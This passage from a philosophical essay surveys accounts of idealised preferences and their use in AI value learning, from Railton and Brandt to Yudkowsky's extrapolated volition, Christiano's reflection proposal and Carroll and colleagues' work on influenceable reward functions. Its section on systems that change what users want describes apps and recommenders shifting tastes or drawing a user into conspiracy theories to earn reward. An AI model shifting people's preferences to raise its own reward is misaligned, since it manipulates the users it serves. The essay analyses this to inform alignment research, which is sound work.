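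Smith also thought that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in the same circumstances. Maya's liking for cake can count as one of her circumstances, so they wouldn't all have to eat the same lunch, but they would have to agree on what someone with her tastes should eat. This is a bold prediction about human psychology, and Lewis's account doesn't depend on it.

### Asking for advice

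Adding information can also cause problems. Someone who wants to see a film tonight needs to look up the showing times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up, so copying that self's desires would imply that looking them up has no value to the actual person. crazy88's post uses this example to explain why several philosophers turned to what the ideal self would advise the actual person to do, rather than what the ideal self desires for itself.

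A similar problem arises with tastes. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self may long to work on a hard problem, but we can learn little from this about what would make the labourer's life go well.

Peter Railton dealt with both cases in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagined giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton called the result A+. His test is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ doesn't want more information, since he already has all of it, but he might want to want it if he were in A's place.

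In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows that the illness is partly dehydration and that milk would make it worse because it is hard to digest. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

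On Railton's view, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus chooses them. Lonnie-Plus chooses them because he knows those facts, so his verdict is evidence of what is good for Lonnie. By contrast, Sobel defines a subjective account as one on which the right sort of desire makes something good for the person. Two people could apply the same procedure to Lonnie and disagree about whether the verdict makes the liquids good for him or only shows that they are.

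Railton's account also gives approximation a clear meaning, because Lonnie's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for him. But Railton warned that giving a person all this knowledge may change the desires we hoped to measure. A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he acquired by becoming A+.

The advisor also needs a standard for giving advice, and Shemmer points out that the procedure doesn't supply one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an advisor who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might be cruel. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which the account was supposed to define.

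Railton's wording partly answers this, because A+ has to imagine being in A's place and would therefore be choosing the hard work for himself. The answer is incomplete if A+ can't set aside his present desires. An engineer who isn't trying to define well-being could instruct a simulated advisor to be kind, but the advice would then depend heavily on the advisor's idea of kindness.

### The procedures side by side

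| Account | What it takes from the actual person | What it changes | Who or what gives the verdict | What the verdict is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Present desires | Foresight of every option's consequences | The person, with better foresight | The person's own future good |
| Rawls | Aims, abilities and circumstances | Knowledge of the facts and careful reflection on each plan | The person, after reflecting | The person's plan of life |
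| Brandt | Existing desires | Repeated, vivid exposure to facts and logic | Whichever desires survive | What it is rational for the person to want and do |
| Harsanyi | Existing preferences | Facts, care in reasoning and state of mind | The person, after correction | The person's true preferences |
| Lewis | Dispositions to desire to desire things | Imaginative acquaintance with the thing | "We", who may be only the speaker | What is valuable |
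| Smith | Desires and circumstances | True beliefs and more coherent desires | The fully rational self | What the actual person has reason to do |
| Railton | Constitution, tastes and circumstances | Complete knowledge and unlimited powers of thought | A+, as an advisor | What the actual person should want in their own situation |

The last column affects which account suits a model of what someone wants. Suppose Maya knew everything about the job abroad and her father's illness, and chose to stay near him for his sake, although her life would have gone better abroad. She would then want, on full information, something that wasn't best for her. Sobel notes that theories of well-being have usually counted only some of a person's informed desires towards her good, and that philosophers have struggled to specify which. An investigator trying to find out what Maya wants can count all of them.

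### Idealising and extrapolating

Anyone who wants to compute an improved person's preferences has to specify how to get from the actual person to the improved one. crazy88's post usefully distinguishes idealised agents from extrapolated ones. An *idealised* agent is a version of the person with certain perfect features, such as knowing every truth of logic, however the agent came to have them. An *extrapolated* agent is what the actual person would become after specified changes or experiences, and may be far from perfect.

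Christiano's lookup table covers many extrapolated versions of Maya. For example, it shows what she would choose after reading about nutrition for a month, because reading is a sequence of observations. It has no entry for a version of Maya who thinks infinitely fast, because nothing she could observe would make her think that fast.

Brandt's procedure comes close to extrapolation, because it describes a process that a person could begin to undergo. Railton simply gives A unlimited powers, but he also suggests a way to connect the actual person with A+. We often know how someone's desires would respond to a small change in belief, as when Lonnie learns what the milk would do to him. A large change can consist of many small ones. If the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton admits is a big "if", we could follow them all the way to A+.

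### Extrapolated volition for one person

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A system might have to work this out for individuals before it could do so for everyone. crazy88's post examines this individual form and stresses that it is meant to help a machine learn about a person's good, not to define that good as the philosophers' accounts do. It can therefore be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, whereas a definition has to give the right answer in every case.

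In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky described the basic method, which has four steps.

1. Observe the person and build a model that accurately predicts her decisions.
2. Separate what she ultimately wants from what she believes about the world.
3. Replace her beliefs with the machine's more accurate ones.
4. Run the model again and see what it chooses.

Suppose the person with the glass values drinking water at 10, drinking bleach at −1,000 and leaving the glass alone at 0. She is 99.9% sure that the glass contains water, so drinking has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, and the model from step 1 correctly predicts that she will drink. The machine has correct information that the glass contains bleach. When this replaces her belief in the model, the value of drinking falls to −1,000, and the model predicts that she would leave the glass alone. If there is a tap nearby,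 it predicts that she would drink water from the tap.

To write this in the report's notation, we can let the planner p take her beliefs B as well as her reward function R. Her policy is then

π = p(R, B),

and with the machine's beliefs B* the procedure computes p(R, B*).

The second step assumes the model has already been divided into parts, because the machine can't replace B until it knows which part is B. Her reaching for the glass would also make sense if she believed it contained bleach and wanted to drink bleach. In that case her beliefs are already accurate, so the third step changes nothing and the machine hands her the glass. The lookup table would show that she puts the glass down when someone reads her the label. Most of us would accept this as proof that she wanted water, but the table would also fit an account in which she wants bleach until somebody mentions it. We reject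 that account because we assume that people's basic wants don't work this way.

Few people would dispute that assumption, so the procedure works well in the bleach case. It helps much less with Maya, who knows what is on the tray. If her beliefs are already accurate, the rerun model will choose as she does now. The machine would also have to replace her planner with a better one, p*, and compute p*(R, B*). If the sight of cake tempts her, removing that temptation leads her to choose salad, but if her plans to eat well put pressure on her, removing that pressure leads her to choose cake. Both accounts fit everything she does, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies in full to the choice between them.

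Yudkowsky expected this part to be hard. He wrote that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that neither a single alteration followed by prediction nor infinite knowledge would be enough to get a coherent utility function out of it. He defended the approach by comparing it with chess. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but once a programmer has defined a winning position, search through the possible continuations defines perfect play, which the programmer can then try to approximate. The comparison is a good argument for having a precise definition before anyone can compute it. However, the rules of chess determine what counts as winning, while the method provides no rule for telling wants from everything else in a person's head, which the second step requires.

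### Christiano's formal proposal

Christiano found a way to avoid this step in 2012, about three years before he posed the easy goal inference problem. He wanted to give an AI system a goal he could define mathematically, even if nobody could calculate its value.

The definition starts from detailed recordings of one person's brain and behaviour. The simplest programs that would reproduce the recordings serve as a description of how that person would respond to anything. The definition then places this simulated person in an imaginary environment, with unlimited computing power and vast amounts of time to reflect. The simulated person can study, run experiments, consult simulations of other people and redesign the environment. Eventually they write down a utility function, and the AI system's goal is to maximise that function, whatever it turns out to be. In short,

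U = the output of person H after reflecting in environment E.

Running the simulation would be impossible in practice, but the system could instead estimate its probable output. Similarly, we can be confident, without simulating a stranger's brain, that the stranger would not choose to drink bleach. The system's estimates would improve as it learned more about people.

Under this definition, a model of Maya only has to predict what she would do, including her mistakes. Maya herself sorts her wants from her mistakes, so nobody has to find her wants inside the model. Christiano's method is therefore extrapolation in crazy88's sense and does not require decomposition.

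The definition still needs the normative assumption that the simulated Maya's final answer is correct, although anything she does along the way may be a mistake. She might have given that answer because she was lonely, or because an argument she met in her thousandth year had misled her. She might also have changed so much by then that the real Maya would not recognise her. Maya could read the answer and conclude that her simulated self had gone wrong, but the AI system would still treat it as correct by definition.

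The designers also choose the environment. If they fill the library with books on nutrition and none on the pleasures of food, they may influence the result as much as Maya does. Unlimited time would give her a better chance of noticing the gap than a month of reading would, but she would have to want to look for it.

### Three verdicts on one lunch

The accounts can disagree even about a person whose psychology we know completely. Suppose the canteen now also sells a half portion of cake with a half portion of salad. As in the example of Armstrong's procedure, Maya's craving for cake has a strength of 6 at the tray and 3 in the morning, and her wish for less sugar has a strength of 4. An investigator consults the lookup table and learns three more things about her. Vivid reminders of the facts about sugar weaken the craving by a sixth and leave the wish unchanged. Once she has fully imagined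 both ways of eating, she wants to be someone who wants the salad. If she turns down cake she can see, she thinks about it all afternoon and eats a packet of biscuits at four o'clock.

| Account | Lunch when she orders in the morning | Lunch when she is at the tray | Reason for the verdict at the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Salad | Cake | The craving survives the facts with a strength of 5, which is still more than 4 |
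| Lewis | Salad | Salad | She desires the cake but doesn't value it |
| Railton | Salad | Half of each | Her advisor knows about the biscuits |

In the morning, all three accounts recommend salad, so a colleague who orders for Maya before work can ignore the dispute. At the tray, they recommend three different lunches. On Railton's account, Maya's case is like that of the film-goer who needs to look up showing times. A fully informed Maya with complete self-control would not need the half portion, but she might well recommend it to the Maya who will be near the biscuits at four. She might also recommend ordering in the morning more often.

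Different facts would have changed the verdicts. If the reminders had halved the craving, Brandt's procedure would have recommended salad at the tray, and if Maya forgot about missed cake within minutes, Railton's advisor would probably have done the same. But the investigator can't learn from more facts whether to care most about the craving surviving reflection, about Maya wishing she didn't have it, or about how her afternoon will go, and each account assumes an answer.

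Christiano's proposal would let the simulated Maya read Brandt, Lewis and Railton and decide which of them, if any, was right. The designers would still have to choose which version of Maya to simulate, and one who has just finished breakfast might begin her reflection differently from one standing in front of the tray.

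## Whose preferences count when a person changes

What Maya would want on reflection would probably change as she aged. At 25 she may want adventure above all, and at 60 she may want to live near her family. Her younger and older selves might still disagree even if an idealisation procedure gave both of them full information and plenty of time to think. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raised four objections to identifying a person's good with what she would prefer if she were fully informed. The same difficulties arise when we try to learn what a person wants by consulting an idealised version of her.

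### Ideal selves at different times

When a person's outlook changes, her fully informed counterpart's outlook changes too. Maya therefore has an ideal advisor for each moment of her life, and some of these advisors will contradict each other. This is Sobel's first objection, which crazy88's post calls "too many voices".

The post considers three replies. We could listen to a single advisor, but choosing one from any particular moment looks arbitrary. We could combine the advice, but we would need a rule for weighing one advisor's preferences against another's. Or we could claim that all the advisors would agree, which is a bold prediction that needs defending.

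That prediction is somewhat plausible, because the advisors all know the same facts, including how Maya will feel at every age, so any disagreement that came from ignorance would disappear. But they could still disagree about how much a fact matters. The advisor aged 25 may know that at 60 Maya will miss her family and still think the adventure is worth it.

### Living every life in turn

Sobel's next two objections rest on the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. If Maya spent 20 years abroad and then tried the life near her father, she would experience it as a return, not as the life of someone who had never left.

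Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible way around this. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. His second objection is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. An advisor who also remembers running a company in Singapore may recall Maya's quiet evenings with her father and no longer see what was good about them. The third objection is that the process might drive the advisor insane. Requiring a sane advisor might leave no one who qualifies, since perhaps anyone similar enough to Maya to speak for her would go insane.

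Sobel's claim that some lives have to be lived to be understood is plausible. Maya can't learn how a fruit tastes from descriptions of it. But she can know that she would hate prison without going there, and she can learn a lot about a job from people who have done it. These cases don't refute Sobel, who made the claim only about *some* lives, but they show that we can't assume it is true of the lives Maya is choosing between. An advisor helping her choose between two jobs needs to understand the life she would have in each, not every life she might have led.

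Christiano's lookup table provides another reply, because it already contains Maya's opinions of the job abroad and of life near her father after ten years of each, so nobody has to remember both. Shah's description allows false memories, so an investigator could even look up how she would respond to something like Sobel's amnesia procedure. But she may prefer whichever life she has lived. This is the first objection again, and it seems to me the most serious of the four.

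Sobel's two amnesia objections are also weaker against a method for learning what Maya wants than against a definition of her good, because the method can tolerate some errors. An advisor who remembers the evenings with her father imperfectly might still know more about them than Maya does today.

### An advisor with higher standards

In Sobel's fourth objection, the ideal advisor has become so used to perfection that she thinks the actual person would be better off dead. crazy88's post compares her to someone who imagines living with severe mental damage after an accident. That person may judge the damaged life by how far it falls below her present one, though what matters is how good it would be.

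A milder version of this problem could arise at lunch. Suppose the fully informed Maya knows how every meal ever cooked tastes. She may decide that nothing in the canteen is worth eating and advise the actual Maya to skip lunch, which is poor advice because the actual Maya enjoys the cake.

Railton's advisor would avoid this only if he could set his own tastes aside. Adults who love Tolstoy can often tell which picture book a four-year-old will enjoy, so higher standards don't always spoil a person's judgement of what suits someone else. But a designer should not rely on the advisor setting his tastes aside when the advice might be that someone should die.

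A less idealised advisor would be safer. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's suggestion that the limitations we remove when we idealise a person help shape how they value things. Maya may treasure a free Saturday because she gets tired and has few of them. An advisor who never tires and has unlimited time could know this about her and still fail to see the appeal.

### One view of every possible life

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that no individual could hold a single view of all their possible lives that takes in what each is like for the person living it. People often think they could choose well if they had such a view, an ideal Rosati called the "birds-eye point of view".

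Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains the argument by first considering a choice of ice cream. Eating liquorice rather than peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A person would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be like a chameleon, with no character of her own from which to prefer one.

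Norlin replies that this makes the advisor hard to imagine but doesn't prove that she is impossible. He also points to a weaker standard, on which a person is fully informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing. This standard is sensible, because Maya could visit the office abroad, learn what care her father will need and talk to people who have made the same choice without ceasing to be Maya. But under this standard some comparisons will have no answer, because she can't understand one of the lives well enough while remaining who she is.

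Rosati also argued that an advisor may care about things the actual person doesn't care about. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Rosati added that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answered that a person's ideals are part of her motives. Maya's wish to crave cake less would then count from the start. This reply helps people who already have the relevant ideal, but not the woman in Norlin's example, who sees nothing wrong with her remarks.

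### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed more familiar cases of these problems. She argued that some choices, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. People facing such a choice can't decide by imagining how the outcome will feel. Even if they could, they would have to choose whether to go by their present preferences or the ones they would acquire. Paul suggested that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

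The lookup table shows an investigator how Maya would feel about either job after taking it, which removes the problem of ignorance. The change in her preferences is harder to deal with. Suppose she would be glad to have taken whichever job she took. We might let her preferences break the tie, but Bykvist points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we would then have to decide which of her preferences to use.

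The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should give some weight to her past, present and future selves and choose the option they value most on a weighted average.

| Option | Value to Maya ten years ago | Value to Maya now | Value to the Maya who results | Average of all three | Average without the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
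| Job near her father | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

Maya should stay if all three count equally, but go if the past doesn't count. Either policy is defensible. She might think she owes something to the younger self who moved back to be near him, or she might think that self no longer exists to be disappointed.

The scores also need a common scale. As crazy88 notes in a post, comparing one person's scores from different times raises the same difficulty as comparing two people's scores. At 25, Maya may have given a 9 to anything exciting, while at 60 she may give a 9 only to things that involve her grandchildren.

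In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) argued that the most prudent life is one in which a person always acts so as to best coordinate and satisfy her past, present and future desires, and that an act is prudent because of what it contributes to that life. This gives Maya a reason to avoid plans that she would abandon halfway. Bricker admitted that a person could use the theory to make decisions only if she had extraordinary knowledge of the past and future, including what might have happened. Even then, she would have to weigh a desire she satisfied at 25 against one she frustrated at 60.

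### A parliament of possible selves

To combine the voices, crazy88 and the post's co-author adapted an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament to vote on choices and make trades.

Trading lets the members express how much they care. Suppose Maya's parliament has four members, and a coin toss settles any tied vote. They have to decide what she eats for lunch on working days and at birthday parties.

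| Members | Value of cake over salad on working days | Value of cake over fruit at parties |
|---|---|---|
| Two who care most about pleasure | 1 | 5 |
| Two who care most about health | −6 | −1 |

If they vote on each question separately, both votes are tied, and each side can expect to get its way half the time. Each pleasure-lover then gains 3 on average, and each health-lover 3.5. If they agree on salad for working days and cake at parties, each pleasure-lover gains 5 and each health-lover 6. Maya herself might well have settled on that compromise.

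A parliament answers the objection about too many voices because it has a procedure for combining them. It also avoids the two objections about amnesia, because each member lives only one life. It does not clearly avoid the fourth objection, since members whose lives were far better than Maya's may still look down on hers.

Choosing the members is a larger problem. If the machine added one more pleasure-lover, the three pleasure-lovers could win both votes and would have no reason to trade, so Maya would get cake every day. The extra member might be a faithful extrapolation of Maya, perhaps one who took a cookery course. Before any member voted, the designers would have to decide how many paths to simulate, whether two nearly identical versions get two seats, and how much weight to give a version from an unlikely path.

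crazy88's post raises further worries. If most of the paths drove Maya mad, a random selection of members would produce a vote by the mad. Accurate simulations might also be people in their own right, to whom the designers would have obligations. And since no member has lived every life, members may misjudge how good their own lives are compared with the alternatives. The post's authors accept that this last problem could be fatal to a definition of what is good for Maya, but they think they would know more about their own values if they learned how their parliaments had voted. That seems right, at least if they could also see how close the vote was and who had been allowed to take part.

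Another option is to let the actual Maya choose which of her ideal selves to trust. This keeps the decision close to what she cares about now. But it leaves the final choice to the person whose judgement we set out to improve, although a bad choice does limited harm if every candidate is already well informed.

### A system that can change what she wants

Unlike a parliament, which only advises, a system that acts on Maya's preferences can also change them, and changing what she wants may be easier than providing it.

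Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this. They added a *cognitive state* θ, which includes anything that affects how a person evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the state as well as the outside world. The total reward over H steps is then

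Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action and the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. Before anyone can maximise this, they have to decide which θ judges each step. If no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

Suppose an app recommends Maya's lunch for five days. Each day it can either push cake or show a plain menu. She has a strong taste for cake the day after the app pushes it, and her original taste the day after it shows the plain menu.

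| Which taste judges the day | App pushes cake | App shows the plain menu |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | −2 | 0 |
| The strong taste for cake | 3 | 0 |

Five days of pushing cake are worth −10 by Maya's original taste and 15 by the strong taste for cake. If we judge each day by the taste she has that day, the total is −2 + (4 × 3) = 10. The plain menu is worth 0 by all three measures. Even if the app's designer knows all of this about Maya, they may not know what the app should do.

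### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. The table applies them to Maya's app.

| Objective | Who judges each day | Best action for the app | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maya as she is that day | Push cake | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Maya as she ends up | Push cake | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
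| Initial reward | Maya as she started | Plain menu | Can lock in her starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Maya as she would have been without the app | Plain menu | Cannot aim for better preferences than she would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maya as she is that day, but the app must leave the course of her tastes unchanged | Plain menu | Forbids helpful influence |
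| Myopic reward | Maya as she is that day, with no thought for later days | Plain menu | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Maya the designer thinks is right | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every Maya the app could produce, each with a veto | Plain menu | May permit nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained to collect clicks over time come closest to the real-time objective, since people click according to what they like at that moment. In their example, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. They also proved a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to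 the first. If the long-run average reward is higher in the second state than it could ever be in the first, the real-time objective favours causing the change whenever the system plans far enough ahead.

Planning less far ahead helps in Maya's case, because pushing cake for a single day earns −2. But it can make things worse when a misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, because a system that counts only today's clicks will choose that headline every time. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

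With the final-reward objective, the app would push cake even if it had only one day, because Maya would judge the result after her preferences had changed. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human judgements, in which people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences isn't always safe. If a therapy chatbot learned what Charlie wanted when he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking, it might go on encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to doubt them. The objective can also reward an assistant for changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one. His initial preferences favor this, but once he lives as a poet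 he hates it, and the assistant would keep encouraging him anyway. The natural-shifts objective fails in the same case, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

Designers who think they know which preferences are right can use those and ignore the rest. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and Evans and colleagues' correction for impatience as examples of this approach. But a designer who chose Derek's ambition as the right preference would repeat the same mistake.

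ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, lets the system follow a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one state without making it worse for another. With her original taste, Maya would rate every push below doing nothing, so only the plain menu is left. The rule also grows stricter as the system becomes more persuasive, because a policy has to pass under each new taste the system could produce. If the app could turn Maya against eating lunch at all, the rule might not allow it to order her lunch.

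### The same numbers with a different story

Caution seems right when the app is pushing cake, but less so when it recommends a lentil stew that Maya dislikes on Monday and loves from Tuesday. If all the numbers stay the same, five of the eight objectives still require the plain menu, and now they seem to prevent something good for her. Under the real-time objective, the app recommends the stew, and most people would probably favor that choice.

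Carroll and colleagues similarly change the story behind a problem to argue that its formal structure may not determine which objective is correct. In the four accounts of Maya's lunches, too, the numbers fit more than one judgement about what would help her. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better data would not settle which objective is correct.

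Maya could tell the two stories apart herself. She might say that she doesn't want an app to talk her into cake but would like help learning to enjoy lentils. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another. Adding those scores would improve the model by giving the app a basis for treating cake and stew differently. The problem would remain, though, because an app that can change her taste for cake might also change her opinion about which tastes it may change.

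The examples show that each of the eight objectives fails in at least one very simple situation, but they use no data from real people and do not prove that every possible objective would fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that designers can find acceptable trade-offs, because people often manage to help each other without a theory of changing preferences, as a good friend might by cooking Maya the stew and leaving the cake alone.

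### Work since 2025

*Moral Change or Noise* (2025) examines moral judgements that people revise over time, and reports that AI models performed much better for some groups of participants than for others. If a person answers a question differently the second time, a developer has to decide which answer to use. The later answer is better if the person has worked out what they think, but not if they have stopped weighing all the information in front of them. The developer can't tell which happened from the two answers alone, and so needs to know why the person's answer changed.

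The problem also arises for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences will fit them less and less well as their values change. The initial-reward objective has the same weakness when one person changes.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should govern how AI systems influence preferences rather than treat preferences as fixed targets. They distinguish momentary wants from practical goals, lasting commitments and broad values, all of which can change. From a review of the psychology, they report that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Maya is divided between cake and salad, so an app could shift her preference without anyone intending it.

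Even a plain menu has to list something first, and if cake is at the top, Maya may choose it and like it more afterwards. This is a strong reason to doubt that a designer can leave her tastes alone. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a system that does nothing, but concede that it is hard to say what doing nothing would be in practice.

Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection, that limit manipulation, and that leave people more capable when the future is uncertain. These aims are attractive but can conflict. An app could make Maya's preferences coherent by getting her to want nothing but cake. She might even endorse the change afterwards, as Bob would endorse his conspiracy theories, so her approval is not enough unless we also know how she came to approve.

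## What could give idealised preferences authority

If an app changed Maya's tastes until she approved of the results, her approval would not show what she had wanted. An idealisation procedure also changes her, then uses the preferences of the person she has become. Anyone who defers to those preferences has to explain why they should overrule the ones Maya has now.

### A watch and the time

The philosopher David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued this point using the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check the watch's battery, because a weak battery may make it run slow. The check makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right, and nobody would have this reason to check the battery.

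Enoch challenged the constituting view, on which Maya's preferences make things good for her. If that view is right, there is no independent fact about what is good for her that better preferences could get right. Enoch concluded that people who hold this view have a natural reason to count her actual preferences but no comparable reason to replace them with idealised ones. His challenge doesn't apply to the tracking view, which holds that there is such a fact.

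One reply is that idealisation gives more plausible results, since it avoids implying that bleach is good for the person who reaches for it. Enoch granted this for the sake of argument, but objected that we could invent many theories to fit the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another reply, which Lewis suggested, is that people already idealise when they are unsure whether something would be good for them, by trying to imagine it fully. Enoch answered that they do this because they think there is something to discover. He imagined theorists who don't believe in God but hold that an act is religiously required if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. Believers might consult such a prophet too, but only because they think he senses God's will, and the theorists can't appeal to that.

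He made one exception, for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. They don't have to justify idealisation by ordinary practice. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their accounts as revisions of this kind, so the exception covers several of the challenge's main targets.

### What a desire is for

Sobel agreed that idealisation should help a person get some facts right, but he thought these were ordinary facts about what each option would be like. His example is a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. The tester can do all this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression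 of each flavour, and her liking then determines which one wins.

On this view, information matters because it shows people what they desire. A desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she pictures, but she would get a different one.

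Sobel also denied that a person's actual desires are more her own than her idealised ones. A visitor who asks a local where to eat doesn't regard the desire she will form on hearing the answer as alien. People also feel alienated from some desires they already have, as Maya may from her craving.

Enoch was not persuaded. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the observation that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. In 2005 he had made a similar complaint about Donald Hubin, who counts only what people actually want for its own sake. He thought any restriction on which desires count needs a reason. But Sobel has given one, which is that if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it is natural to ask whether she wants that thing or something she has confused with it.

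So the reply succeeds, but it justifies much less than most idealisation procedures include. It supports Sidgwick's foresight and Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, but gives no reason to make Maya calmer, more consistent or more impartial between this year and next, unless that would help her see her options accurately. It also helps little with her choice at the tray, because she already knows what cake is like. The ice-cream test doesn't solve her problem either. The tester has to make the taster equally hungry for every flavour, but a test just after breakfast and a test at noon would both meet that condition, and Maya might choose differently in each.

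### Red cars under street lamps

Jurjako (2024), in *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*, questioned the lesson of the watch by comparing reasons with colours. Colour seems to belong to objects themselves, but different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same to us, and the hues we see form a circle while wavelengths form a line. Some philosophers therefore hold that an object is red if it tends to look red to normal viewers in normal conditions. On this view, a viewer can still be wrong about a colour. A red BMW, for example, doesn't look red under sodium lamps at night, and someone unsure of its colour would do well to look again in daylight.

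His account of reasons has the same form:

p is a reason for X to do F if and only if X is disposed to do F on the basis of p, in conditions where X is rational.

Jurjako argued that Enoch drew too strong a conclusion from the watch example. A procedure for finding something out must be able to get it wrong, but what it is meant to find out may still depend on our responses. One look at the car can mislead us about how it would look in daylight. Similarly, a politician's quip stops being funny once we realise it only worked because we misheard the heckler, yet hardly anyone thinks jokes are funny regardless of what amuses people.

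Enoch held that our practices treat values as independent of us, but Jurjako cites surveys in which people treated some moral questions as objective and others as matters of personal opinion. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, raised doubts about this use of the surveys and thought they were better read as favouring neither side. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replied that neutrality is enough for his purpose, because Enoch's argument works only if ordinary thought is committed to independent values. That seems right, though the surveys were about matters like abortion, and people may think differently about what is good for themselves.

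The comparison with colour shows that the constituting view can allow for mistakes, but not which conditions are normal. For colour, Jurjako suggests that daylight has a special role because colour vision helped our ancestors recognise things by day. We have no similar reason to treat the tray or the morning order as the normal condition for choosing lunch. Jurjako accepts that people's reasons vary more than their experiences of colour, but sets this difference aside because he needs only the shared structure. Someone who builds a model of Maya has to address it, because most of the dispute about her lunches is over which conditions to trust.

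The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that subjectivism itself requires idealisation, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind. He thinks both sides have overlooked that idealisation can serve very different purposes in such a theory. It might establish what a person's attitude is, instead of giving her a better one. Maya says that she values her health, but she may never have asked whether this rules out cake at her father's birthday. Working out what her existing attitudes imply would then be part of finding out what she values. Such an argument could meet Enoch's challenge without appealing to any fact outside her. It would still fail where her attitudes conflict, because something has to determine which of them she should revise.

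### Someone we might not recognise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess was once that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value them. He came to doubt that this could provide an authoritative standard, mainly because it is hard to choose how to idealise her.

He began with a machine that has no such difficulty, because its programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a fixed place in its code. We could make the machine far more intelligent and check that the line was still there. But we wouldn't need to idealise the machine to learn its goal, because we could read the line. Human beings have no such line, so if a procedure changes what Maya wants, we can't look up her real values to see whether it preserved them.

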